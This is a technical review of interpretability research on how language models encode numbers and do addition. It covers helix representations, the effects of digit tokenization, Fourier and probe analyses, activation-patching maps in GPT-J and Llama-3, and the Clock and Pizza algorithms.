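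One check by Kantamneni and Tegmark suggests that, in GPT-J, positions on the period-100 circle change smoothly from number to number rather than in jumps. They fitted the circle without any of the numbers that end in 3 and then projected those numbers onto it. The number 93 landed between 89 and 95, but if positions changed in jumps, it would have landed on the same point as 95. Levy and Geva's own plot of Llama 3 8B also shows numbers advancing around an arc, with a separate arc for 0 to 99 that resembles the break at 100 in GPT-J.

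The magnitude line fits the helix more loosely. The helix includes a linear component, and its slow waves also rise and fall with magnitude over long stretches, so a linear probe could approximate $a$ or $\log a$ well from the helix's nine components, even if the model has no separate direction for either. The circles also partly explain the string-like similarity between 37 and 47, since the two numbers share their positions at periods 2, 5 and 10. But edit distance treats every replaced digit alike, while a period-10 circle puts 37 much closer to 38 than to 32. The ratings could show which of these patterns the models follow, but the averages reported so far do not separate them.

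So for numbers up to 99, the linear, base-ten and helical accounts mostly describe different projections of one structure. Even in this range, PCA outperforms the helix on some tasks, which shows that the structure has further parts. There is less evidence for numbers above 99.

The causal evidence is much stronger for the whole helix than for its individual components. Replacing the whole activation with the formula preserves most of GPT-J's ability to add, but it changes all nine components together, so it does not show what each one does. Levy and Geva's edits do isolate a single circle, but the model usually does not give the specific wrong answer they predict. The helix suggests a possible reason. Rotating the ones-digit circle by half a turn should change 375 to 370, but 375 is odd and 370 is even. If the model also has a period-2 circle, the edit leaves that circle in the position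 for an odd number, and it leaves the linear component at 375. The later layers then receive a vector that does not match any number, so an answer close to 370 but not equal to it would be unsurprising.

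## How tokenization shapes the encoding of numbers

The helix describes numbers that a model reads as a single token. Tokenizers usually split a longer number such as 1234 into several tokens, and the developer decides where the splits fall. That decision affects what each token position can represent and how much of an answer the model has to produce in one step.

### Ways of splitting 1234

Early tokenizers had no rule for numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 used byte pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pieces of text that most often occur side by side. As Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, point out, this can give 710 its own token but not 711, and it splits four-digit numbers in different places. Many developers have since adopted fixed rules:

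| Rule | Tokens for 1234 | Tokens for 1234567 | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token per digit | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Qwen, Mistral, Gemma |
| Groups of up to three from the left | 123, 4 | 123, 456, 7 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 |
| Groups of up to three from the right | 1, 234 | 1, 234, 567 | Arcee's Trinity Large |

Arcee documents its own rule for tokenizing numbers in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). The descriptions of the other models come from outside researchers. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen, Google's PaLM and the early Llama models tokenize each digit separately, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of one to three digits. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B also use single-digit tokens, and *Broken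 Tokens?* (2025) shows that Llama-3.1 splits 1000000 from the left, as 100|000|0. Some developers of closed models do not disclose their tokenizers.

### Misaligned groups in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

When a tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, a token's place value depends on how many digits follow it. In 123|4 the token 123 stands for 1,230, and in 123|45 it stands for 12,300. When the tokenizer groups from the right, the last token always holds the hundreds, tens and ones.

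Singh and Strouse measured what this costs on sums of two numbers with seven to nine digits. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 normally group from the left, but a comma after every third digit from the right forces the other grouping:

- From the left: 830|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 118|315|36
- From the right: 8|302|080 + 3|529|456 = 11|831|536

Commas raised the accuracy of the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent, and that of GPT-4 from 84.4 to 98.9 per cent. Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas in GPT-3.5, so familiarity with commas doesn't explain the gain. Extra tokens don't explain it either, because separators that kept the digits grouped from the left didn't improve accuracy as much.

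Nearly all the damage in GPT-3.5 came from sums whose answer is longer than both operands, as in the example. The model got only 8.25 per cent of these sums right. It always got the first three digits right, and its errors almost always included the fourth. Singh and Strouse leave the mechanism open, but the example suggests one. The operands' first tokens, 830 and 352, add up to 1182, or 1183 with the carry from the next group. The answer's first token can hold only the 118, so the 3 has to go at the start of the second token, even though it comes from adding the operands' first tokens.

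These models are long out of date, and the effect varied even among them. It was weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo. The finding influenced later designs, and Arcee cites it as the reason for grouping digits from the right. Ni (2026) notes in the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* that it is often impossible to change the tokenizer of a trained model. In that case, the improvement has to come from the prompt. GPT-3.5 recovered most of the lost accuracy when it first repeated the problem with commas, but much less when it used commas only in the answer.

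### What one forward pass must settle

A model that has a token for 578 answers "347+231=" in one forward pass, a single run through all its layers, so it has to compute all three digits together. If it answers 568, training penalizes the whole token and gives no credit for the two correct digits. A model with single-digit tokens takes three passes and gets a separate training signal for each digit. But it writes the hundreds digit first, and that digit can depend on a carry from columns it has not written yet. In 347+231, the first digit is 3+2=5, but in 347+261=608, the tens column produces a carry that makes the first digit 6. A later section shows that computing this carry in advance is a common point of failure.

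Singh and Strouse wanted someone to train the same architecture on the same data with different number tokenizers. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) did this on a small scale, with four-layer transformers that learned only three-digit addition. They tokenized the operands either as single digits or as whole numbers, did the same for the answers, and tested all four combinations. They also reversed the digits so that the ones came first and the model didn't have to anticipate carries.

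Models learned quickly and reliably only when they wrote their answers digit by digit, regardless of how they read the operands. The effect of output format on final accuracy is less clear. Among the five best checkpoints of each type, models that read digits and wrote whole numbers averaged 98.9 per cent, and models that read whole numbers and wrote digits averaged 98.6 per cent. Models that both read and wrote whole numbers averaged 85.3 per cent, so reading digits also seems to help, at least when the answer is a single token.

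Baeumel and colleagues then trained linear probes at the "=" position. In models that wrote single digits, the probes could decode the ones digit, which was due next, but hardly anything about the other two. In models that wrote whole numbers, the probes could decode all three digits by the last layer. When they restored the normal digit order, models that wrote single digits had to look ahead. Probe accuracy for the second digit, where guessing gives 10 per cent, rose from 11 to 29 per cent in models that also read single digits, and from 12 to 69 per cent in models that read whole numbers. The 29 per cent may understate how much the model has worked out, because to write the first digit it needs to know only whether the next column produces a carry, not which digit that column leaves behind.

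Writing 578 as one token does not prevent a model from computing its digits separately. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for MLP neurons whose activations depend on the digits in one column, and swapped one column's group of neurons at a time. With 347+231=578 as the base input and 261+512=773 as the source input, swapping the ones group should give 573. In sums without carries, the answer changed to exactly the predicted number this often:

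| Model | Ones | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The effects were fairly specific. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the hundreds group raised the probability of the predicted answer from 0.2 to 45.8 per cent, while no other mixture of base and source digits gained more than about 5 percentage points. However, the intervention is coarse. In that model, it covers about ten layers, and the three groups together include about 60 per cent of the MLP neurons in a layer. The figures also use the selection threshold that worked best for each group.

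### A periodic spectrum is not a readable residue

Tokenization also influences whether a model develops periodic number codes in the first place. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, studied the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999. Their first measurement is the Fourier spectrum. If $x_n$ is the embedding of $n$ and $N$ is 1,000, the component at frequency $\nu$ is

$$F_\nu=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x_n\,e^{-2\pi i\nu n}.$$

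A spike at $\nu=1/10$ means that part of the embedding repeats every 10 numbers. The second measurement is a linear probe for the residue, the remainder of $n$ after division by a period $T$. For $T=10$ the residue is the last digit. Fu and colleagues score the probe with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 per cent for a perfect reading:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/T}{1-1/T}.$$

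Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every system examined. The systems included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures such as Mamba, and GloVe, an older method that derives word vectors from counts of neighbouring words. Even a count of how often each number occurs in the training text has the same spikes, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

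Such a spike does not guarantee that a linear probe can read the residue. Fu and colleagues prove this with embeddings that have just one coordinate:

$$x_n=A\cdot(n\bmod 10)+B\cdot\lfloor n/10\rfloor.$$

The first term depends on the last digit and the second on the number of full tens. With $A=5$ and $B=0.03$, 37 maps to 35.09, 47 to 35.12 and 38 to 40.09. Numbers with the same last digit cluster together, and a probe can separate the ten clusters. With $B=50$, 37 maps to 185, 38 to 190 and 47 to 235. The numbers are now in their ordinary order, so the last digit cycles from 0 to 9 a hundred times. A linear probe can divide a line into at most ten stretches, one for each digit, so it classifies at most 10.9 per cent of the numbers correctly. Yet the spike at period 10 has the same height in both cases, because it depends only on $A$.

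With many coordinates, the probe looks for the direction $v$ that maximizes

$$\frac{v^\top S_B\,v}{v^\top S_W\,v},$$

where $S_B$ measures how far apart the averages of the residue classes are and $S_W$ measures the spread within each class. The spikes fix the total size of $S_B$ but contain no information about whether the class averages differ in directions where $S_W$ is small.

Trained networks can also have a strong periodic signal without probes being able to recover the corresponding digit. Fu and colleagues trained several architectures, each with roughly 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of web text with the Llama 3 tokenizer. Probes on the transformer reached a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 96 per cent for odd and even and 85 per cent for the last digit. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, had a stronger period-10 signal than the transformer, but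 its probes stayed at chance.

The result weakens one argument from the previous section. Štefánik and colleagues found that the same frequencies are strongest in the number embeddings of eight models, but much of that agreement might arise because the models' training texts contain each number at similar rates. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching experiments provide stronger evidence because they measured the effect on answers.

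### Which training conditions make residues readable

To find out what in the text matters, Fu and colleagues trained the transformer again on altered data or with restricted context. The spikes survived every change, but the probes for the last digit did not:

| Training condition | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4% |
| At most eight number tokens can interact | 77.2% |
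| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most two number tokens can interact | 53.0% |
| No number token can interact with another | 45.0% |
| Context of two tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers exchanged for sequences from other documents | 28.8% |
| Every number replaced at random, overall frequencies kept | chance |

The words around a number and the other numbers nearby therefore both contribute. Frequencies alone are enough to produce the spikes but not to make the last digit readable.

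Architecture also matters. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, two modern recurrent designs, came close to the transformer. Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, raised the LSTM's score on the last digit from chance to 39 per cent. The effect of the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, depended on the architecture. Replacing the common AdamW with the newer Muon raised the transformer's kappa from 72.1 to 85.4 per cent but lowered Mamba-2's from 80.1 to 76.7.

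In eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, kappa was above 98 per cent for periods 2, 5 and 10. For period 7 it was near chance in all except DeepSeek-V3, the largest, which reached 84.4 per cent.

A model may not use a residue in calculation even if the residue can be read from its representations. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of their transformers on addition with six and nine digits, and the one trained on the original text learned faster than the one trained on text with randomly replaced numbers. But the random replacement also removed everything else a model can learn about numbers from text, so the advantage may not come from the residues.

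### Models trained only on addition

When a model is trained without ordinary text, the tokenizer can determine whether periodic codes appear. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums, using two optimizers and two random starting points for each. When the operands had up to nine digits and took up to three tokens, every run produced the same spectral spikes, and probes for periods 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect. When every operand and sum fitted into one token, the spectra varied from run to run and the probes stayed near chance. Under AdamW, the model from one starting point suddenly became able to solve new sums after 1.5 to 2 billion training tokens, while the model from the other never did. Baeumel's models that wrote numbers whole also learned unreliably.

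Fu and colleagues explain the difference by what happens at the boundary between tokens. For groups aligned by place value, each token of the answer is

$$c_i=(a_i+b_i+\gamma_i)\bmod 1000,$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the matching tokens of the operands and $\gamma_i$ is the carry into that group. In 1|234 + 5|900 = 7|134, the last tokens add up to 1134 and the model has to write 134. Addition that wraps around at 1,000 rewards a code that also wraps around, and 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000. In a sum like 347+231=578 nothing wraps. The training examples would be the same if numbers started again at 1,111, so they give the model no reason to prefer periods that fit the decimal system.

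Two variations support this explanation. On six-digit sums, models developed the usual spikes and readable residues with three-digit tokens, but neither with six-digit tokens. Changing the number base also changed the periods. Models trained in base 15 had readable residues modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the probes stayed at chance even though sums also wrap around, so wrapping alone is not enough to produce readable residues. Fu and colleagues suggest that a base helps when it splits into factors with no common divisor greater than 1, as 10 splits into 2 and 5, because the model can then work on smaller, separate problems.

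### Assembling a number from several tokens

When Llama's tokenizer splits 1234 into 123|4, the embedding of the last token contains only the 4. Attention can bring in the 123, and probes suggest that it does. Fu and colleagues probed the middle layers at the last token of numbers up to 999,999. In Llama-3-8B, they could read the last two digits with a kappa of 98.5 per cent and the last three with 92.1 per cent. For 123|4, reading the last two digits, 34, requires the 3 from the previous token.

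Evidence from interventions suggests otherwise, at least for single-digit tokens. In Mistral-7B, as the previous section described, patching the last digit of 9999 into 5678 transferred only that digit. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model recomputes the number at each position instead of updating the value from the previous position. On this account, later layers collect the digits from their separate positions, and the sum does not depend on the value assembled at the last digit. The test covers one sum at one layer, and Zhu and colleagues could not explain why patching the last digit had a larger effect than expected in early layers.

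The same swap could show whether a model with three-digit tokens combines the digit groups into one number. If patching the last token of 999|9 into 123|4 made the model calculate with 9999, the last position would hold the whole number. If the model calculated with 1239, the groups would still be separate. The probe results are compatible with both outcomes.

Errors also hint at how models assemble answers. When the digits were grouped from the right, GPT-3.5 got 25 of Singh and Strouse's 1,300 sums wrong. In 24 of those 25, the last digit of a token was off by one, and this is the digit that a carry from the next group would change.

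### Comparing models with different tokenizers

Differences in tokenization complicate comparisons between models. Baeumel and colleagues (2026) surveyed 120 papers on numerical or mathematical reasoning and found that only 11 mentioned how the models tokenize numbers. Another 83 compared models that use single-digit tokens with models that use multi-digit tokens without noting the difference.

One part of Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares methods for finding a circuit, the set of components and connections that carries out a task. It scores the methods by how strongly the model favours one answer over another. Llama-3.1 8B can give 42 or 47 as one token, but a model that produces one digit per token begins both answers with 4, so its first token can't distinguish them. The benchmark therefore excludes Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5, which use single-digit tokens,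 from its arithmetic circuits, and its published comparison of methods on arithmetic uses only Llama-3.1.

The benchmark still includes Gemma-2 in its search for a carry variable, where Gemma-2 scores at chance and Llama scores somewhat better. Mueller and colleagues think tokenization is the likely reason. In "17+25=", the last token of the second operand is 25 for Llama but 5 for Gemma-2, so the same experiment patches the activations of different tokens in the two models. But Gemma-2 is also about a quarter of Llama's size and much worse at addition, and the benchmark does not separate these explanations.

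## How operand values reach the position where the answer is written

Given the prompt "17+25=", Llama-3 has to produce 42 at the "=" position, and only attention can bring information about 17 and 25 there. Patching can show which layers move this information and whether it passes through other positions first.

### The first causal map of arithmetic

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) were the first to use causal interventions to trace how pretrained models do arithmetic. They mainly tested GPT-J with questions such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?", covering all four operations in six wordings. Operands and results were between 1 and 300, a range in which GPT-J has a single token for each number.

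The base and source questions differed only in their operands. During the source run, Stolfo and colleagues stored the output of every MLP and every attention module (all the heads of one layer together) at every position. They then ran the base question many times, each time replacing one of these outputs with its stored counterpart. This is causal mediation analysis, which treats each module as a possible link in the causal chain from operands to answer. They scored a module $z$ by its indirect effect:

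$$\mathrm{IE}(z)=\frac12\left[\frac{P^*(r_s)-P(r_s)}{P(r_s)}+\frac{P(r_b)-P^*(r_b)}{P^*(r_b)}\right]$$

Here $r_s$ is the answer to the source question and $r_b$ is the answer to the base question. $P$ and $P^*$ are the model's probabilities before and after the patch. If a patch raises the probability of the source answer from 1 to 5 per cent and lowers that of the base answer from 60 to 40 per cent, the two terms are 4 and 0.5, and the indirect effect is 2.25.

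A patch that only damages the calculation also gets a high score. For example, lowering the probability of the base answer from 60 to 10 per cent without raising that of the source answer gives a score of 2.5. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that probabilities exaggerate some effects and hide others. They prefer to use differences in log probability and check each answer separately. Stolfo and colleagues repeated their measurements with log probabilities and found the same modules.

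In GPT-J, the large effects came from three places:

- the first-layer MLP at the tokens of the two operands
- the attention modules at the last token, in layers 11 to 18
- the MLPs at the last token, around layer 20

When the two questions differed only in the operator, the pattern was similar but began at the operator's token. This suggests that attention carries the operands and operator to the last token, where the MLPs compute the result.

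To test that reading, Stolfo and colleagues patched activations between questions with the same result, such as 25+7 and 14+18. Patching a module that carries an operand should still disturb the answer, because the rest of the run uses the old operands, but patching one that carries the result should not, because the result is the same. The attention modules kept their effect, which still peaked at layer 13, while the effect of the MLPs around layer 20 fell sharply.

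The raw scores in the two settings are not on the same scale. When the answers are equal, the formula reduces to $(P^*-P)^2/(2PP^*)$, which registers any change in the probability, up or down, and usually gives smaller values. It is safer to compare shares. The next table gives the share of the total MLP effect, measured on a logarithmic scale, that comes from MLPs at the last token in the second half of the layers:

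| Pairs of questions with | GPT-J | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B | Goat (LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different results | 40.2% | 43.2% | 36.1% | 33.5% |
| The same result | 4.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 7.4% |

The LLaMA models read and write single digits, so their figures cover only problems with one-digit results.

The late MLPs matter much less in other tasks. For factual questions, such as which country Paris is the capital of, their share in GPT-J was 4.2 per cent, and the main effect came from early MLPs at the subject tokens. A model can look up a fact about Paris at the word "Paris", but it can only compute a sum at or after the second operand, because earlier positions receive no information about that operand. When Stolfo and colleagues asked GPT-J to find a number in a text ("Paul has 5 apples and 8 pens. How many pens does Paul have?"), the late MLPs' share was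 8.7 per cent, so a numerical answer alone does not make them important.

Fine-tuning results support the link between calculation and the late MLPs at the last token. Before fine-tuning, Pythia 2.8B solved 0.9 per cent of three-operand problems, and these MLPs had a share of 13.5 per cent. After fine-tuning on such problems, the model solved 39.7 per cent, and the share rose to 24.7 per cent.

### Restricting the transfer to a few layers

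Stolfo's map leaves open how much of the traffic between positions the model needs. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, removed most of that traffic from Llama-3-8B and counted the problems it could still solve. They developed the method on sums of the form A+B+C, with operands from 0 to 100, and divided the model's 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, into three stages:

1. In the waiting stage, no position learns the operands at other positions.
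2. In the transfer stage, the last position can attend to all positions, but every other position attends only to itself.
3. In the remaining layers, the last position also attends only to itself.

In the second and third stages, every position can also attend to the marker at the start of the text. Transformers direct much of their attention to this marker, and blocking that attention ruined the model's performance.

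Waiting works by averaging. After the waiting layers, the experimenters replace the vector at position $t$ with

$$\tilde h_t=\mathbb{E}\big[\,h_t(x')\ \big|\ x'_t=x_t\,\big],$$

the average over prompts $x'$ that have the same token at that position but random operands elsewhere. In 17+25+30, the new vector at 25 is an average over sums with 25 in second place and many different first operands. It can still represent 25 as the second number in a sum of three, but it contains nothing about 17. The vector at the last position contains no operand at all. Mamidanna and colleagues call this context-aware mean ablation.

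Llama-3-8B lost almost no performance with 15 waiting layers, but its performance collapsed with 16. Two transfer layers, 15 and 16, were then enough for the restricted model to solve 99.5 per cent of the A+B+C problems that the full model solves. In the restricted model, the position of 25 never receives the 17, so the model can add three numbers without computing 17+25 at that position.

The table gives results for the same two-layer transfer on other expressions and in Llama-3.1-8B, and for the best restricted versions of two older models. The first figure is the percentage of the full model's correct answers that the restricted model also gets right, and the figure in brackets is the full model's accuracy.

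| Expression | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Pythia-6.9B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+B+C | 99.5 (99.4) | 99.5 (99.8) | – | – |
| A+B−C | 94.4 (93.2) | 97.4 (95.6) | – | – |
| A−B+C | 31.2 (29.6) | 96.7 (97.7) | – | – |
| A−B−C | 99.5 (74.8) | 98.3 (95.6) | – | – |
| A+B | 85.4 (96.2) | 77.1 (95.3) | 62.0 (58.4) | 64.7 (55.9) |
| A−B | 98.7 (89.9) | 88.9 (51.8) | 55.1 (22.6) | 50.6 (35.7) |
| A×B | 71.0 (93.7) | 50.3 (73.7) | 78.0 (13.1) | 79.4 (31.6) |
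| A÷B | 88.7 (96.6) | 77.9 (81.4) | 49.0 (22.0) | 44.0 (31.3) |

Llama-3-8B's low score on A−B+C means little, because the full model rarely solves these problems. Multiplication is a clearer exception, since Llama-3.1-8B loses half of its correct answers there. Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J need longer transfers, of seven and eight layers respectively, starting at layer 9, and still lose many correct answers. GPT-J's transfer stage, layers 9 to 16, covers most of the range in which Stolfo and colleagues found strong attention effects.

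Oddly, A+B survives less well than A+B+C in both Llama models. The wording of the prompt seems to matter here, because Llama-3-8B loses nothing when the same two-number sum is in words:

| Prompt | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| "The sum of 17 and 25 is" | 100% | 100% |
| "What is the sum of 17 and 25? Answer:" | 100% | 100% |
| "If you add 17 to 25, you will get" | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| Word problem about John's and Jane's cookies | 0.5% | 2% |
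| Python program that stores 17 and 25 as `a` and `b` and prints the result | 0.1% | 2% |

The percentages are again shares of the full model's correct answers, and the full model solves at least 99 per cent of each type. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that word problems and code need further components that deal with meaning. A more specific explanation, which nobody has tested, is that the numbers' values move in layers or through positions that the restriction blocks. This follows if the averages keep the prompt's wording and randomize only the numbers, as they do in the main experiment, because the model then still has the words. In the program, for instance, the value 17 may have to reach the `a` inside `print(a + b)` before the last position can use it.

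The early layers still process the tokens during the waiting stage. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four simpler ways of stopping information from passing between positions, such as copying each token's initial vector past the waiting layers or letting each position attend only to itself and the start marker. None of the resulting models solved any problems. The early layers apparently have to encode the context, for example that 25 is the second number in a sum, even though they don't need the value of the first.

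The restricted model's success doesn't prove that the full Llama-3-8B works the same way, because the full model could also exchange numbers earlier without depending on that exchange. Mamidanna and colleagues therefore made a much smaller change to the full model, stopping the last position from attending to other tokens in one layer at a time. Blocking this attention in layer 15 greatly reduced performance on every type of expression, and blocking it in layer 16 did so on all but two. Layer 13 also mattered for A−B+C and A−B−C, which is puzzling because the restricted model solves A−B−C almost perfectly without any transfer in that layer.

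### The heads that carry the operands

Mamidanna and colleagues removed 59 of the 64 attention heads in layers 15 and 16 of the full Llama-3-8B model, and it still got 98.8 per cent accuracy on A+B+C. Of the remaining five heads, one attends mainly to the first operand, one to the second and one to the third. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) patched the same model's heads on two-operand problems such as "226−68=". They also found very few important heads, each of which copies information from a single operand or operator position to the last position.

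Other models show the same concentration. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) switched off each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-7B in turn. Accuracy fell by 10 percentage points or more for only three of them. Without the most important one, in layer 17, accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 96.8 to 42.9 per cent. Baeumel and colleagues found that a few attention modules bring operand information to the last token in every model they studied, including models of up to 70 billion parameters.

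An attention head may still do more than pass on one number unchanged. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) splits the attention of Llama-3.1-8B into finer units. Many of the units active in simple arithmetic fetch only operands that fit certain patterns, and these patterns are varied and unrelated.

### Reading a patching map by layer and position

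A patching map is a grid of token positions and layers. Each cell shows how much the answer changes, on average over many pairs, when the experimenter patches at that position and layer. What the map shows depends on what the patch replaces. Stolfo and colleagues replaced the output of one module, so their map shows where the model adds important information. Patching the residual stream replaces everything that has accumulated at a position up to that layer, so the resulting map shows where the information is available to later layers.

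Take 17+25 as the base and 30+25 as the source, which differ only in the first operand. If attention moves the operands straight to the last position in the middle layers, patching the residual stream should give these answers:

| Patched position | Before the transfer | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| First operand | 55 | 42 |
| "+" | 42 | 42 |
| Second operand | 42 | 42 |
| "=" | 42 | 55 |

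If the first operand is patched before the transfer, attention copies 30 to the last position. Patching it after the transfer has no effect, because the last position already has 17. So the layer at which patching an operand stops having an effect shows where later layers no longer need to read the operand from that position. The number remains there, and a probe may still find it. If the first operand went through another position on the way, the row for that position would show 55 in some middle layers.

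Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, used patching to find the layer at which operand values reach the last position in Llama-3-8B, using three-digit addition with single-token operands and answers. Up to layer 16, patching the last position with activations from another problem never produced that problem's answer, while patching all the other positions together did so about 99 per cent of the time. From layer 17 on, patching the last position always worked and patching the others almost never did. This suggests that the operands did not arrive gradually, since the last position would then have mixed numbers from both problems, and there should have been a range of layers in which neither patch worked.

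Removing attention gave the same boundary. Accuracy fell to about zero when Yan removed all attention from layer 17 onwards, but stayed above 99.9 per cent when the removal began at layer 18. Yan's definitions number the layers from 1, so layer 17 is layer 16 in *All for One*, the second of its two transfer layers. However, Yan's paper doesn't number layers consistently, so the two results may differ by one layer.

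Cells without an effect are harder to interpret because, as Heimersheim and Nanda show, a model may have two copies of the information and need only one. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-specialists, gives the usual rule that an unchanged output means the information was elsewhere, which can be wrong in such cases. Suppose two heads both bring the 17 to the last position. Patching either head alone leaves the other's 17 in place, so the answer may stay at 42. Some models also have backup heads that become active only when the usual ones fail. Patching several heads or positions together can reveal such duplicates.

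### What a whole-vector patch leaves open

When an experimenter replaces the entire vector at 17 with the one from 30, the patch moves everything that differs between the two: size, digits, whether the number is odd or even, and how it looks as a string. The answer 55 shows that the position held something that identifies the number, but not which of these properties the later layers used.

The vector may also contain information from earlier in the prompt. Suppose we patch the vector at the second operand's position from a source prompt, 8+30+25=63, into a base prompt, 5+17+25=47. If later layers use only the 30 from that position, the model should answer 5+30+25=60. If they use a partial sum stored there, 8+30=38, the model should answer 38+25=63. If the source also started with 5, the answer would be 60 in both cases, and the test couldn't distinguish them. As Heimersheim and Nanda stress,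 patching traces only the difference between the two prompts, so a pair of addition prompts also can't reveal which components detect that the task is addition.

The problem is most serious at the last position. Patching its vector from 30+47 into 17+25 gives 77 whether the vector holds the finished answer or only 30 and 47, which later layers then add. Yan calls the switch at layer 17 the "result-writing boundary", but the patching results are equally consistent with the last position having only just received the operands. Probes suggest that the answer begins to form at about this layer. Nikankin and colleagues could read it accurately in Llama-3-8B only at the last position and only from layer 16 on. Mamidanna and colleagues converted the residual stream directly into token scores after each layer, and the right answer was reliably among the top three only from around layer 24.

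## How two operands are combined into a sum

Once attention has brought both operands of "36+59=" to the last position, the model must then compute their sum, 95. Adding the two vectors does not give the correct ones digit. The helix code represents each number as a position on a line and on circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. The positions on the line add up to 95, but on the period-10 circle, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The sum of those two points lies in the direction of 270 degrees, midway between the digits 7 and 8, whereas 5 is at 180 degrees. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms that would produce the right digit, mostly from studies of different models.

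### The Clock algorithm

The Clock algorithm adds the angles instead of the points, as one turns the hand of a clock to add hours:

| Circle | 36 | 59 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | divisible by 5 |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | last digit 5 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | last two digits 95 |

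This calculation has no separate carry step. The period-100 circle turns by the full value of both operands, so it reaches 95 rather than 85, which is the result without the carry. But all four periods divide 100, so 95 and 195 fall at the same point on every circle and differ only in their position on the line.

Adding angles requires multiplying coordinates:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta,\qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

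At period 10, the operands have cosines of −0.81 and 0.81, and both have a sine of −0.59. The angle-addition formulas give the sum a cosine of −1 and a sine of 0, which is the point at 180 degrees. The residual stream only adds vectors, so some nonlinear component must compute or approximate the products in these formulas.

Nanda and colleagues discovered the algorithm in 2023 in a small transformer trained on modular addition, and Zhong and colleagues gave it its name, as *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) recounts. The training data contained only 30 per cent of the possible pairs, but the network eventually solved all the others too. To choose an answer, it compares the resulting angles with those of every candidate $c$. With equal weight on each circle, the score is

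$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_T\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b-c)}{T}.$$

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the network does the same calculation on several circles at once because a single large circle would be imprecise, with neighbouring answers scoring almost as high as the right one. With the four periods of the helix, the correct answer 95 scores 4, its neighbours 94 and 96 score 1.12, and 85 and 105 score 3.81. An answer that is off by 10 is therefore the most likely mistake, and it is also GPT-J's most common one.

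In GPT-J, 46 per cent of the wrong answers were 10 too low and only 28 per cent were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the errors arise in the last step, when the model converts the sum into token scores. These scores tend to favour smaller numbers, which would explain the difference. A missed carry could also make an answer 10 too low, but such errors were not significantly more likely when the ones digits added up to 10 or more.

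Small networks can also learn to do modular addition with the Pizza algorithm. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) gives formulas for this algorithm and the Clock algorithm. A Pizza network adds the operands' points as plain vectors. For 36+59, the resulting vector points to 270 degrees, half the sum of the operands' angles (540 degrees), so later computation can recover the right answer by doubling the angle. The method works poorly when the operands lie on opposite sides of a circle, as the digits 2 and 7 do, because their points cancel out. So a network that represents numbers on circles doesn't necessarily add them with the Clock algorithm.

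### The parts of the calculation in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that GPT-J, which has 28 layers, carries out the Clock algorithm at the last position in three stages:

1. Eleven attention heads, nearly all in layers 9 to 14, bring in the helices of the two operands.
2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum. Four heads in layers 15 to 18, which carry both the operands and the sum, may help.
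3. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert the helix for the sum into token scores, together with five heads, most of them in layers 24 to 26.

The split at layer 19 comes from measuring how each MLP affects the answer. Up to layer 18, most of an MLP's effect passes through later components, and the helix formula for the sum fits the MLP outputs better with each layer. From layer 19 on, the formula fits less well, and more of the effect goes directly to the token scores.

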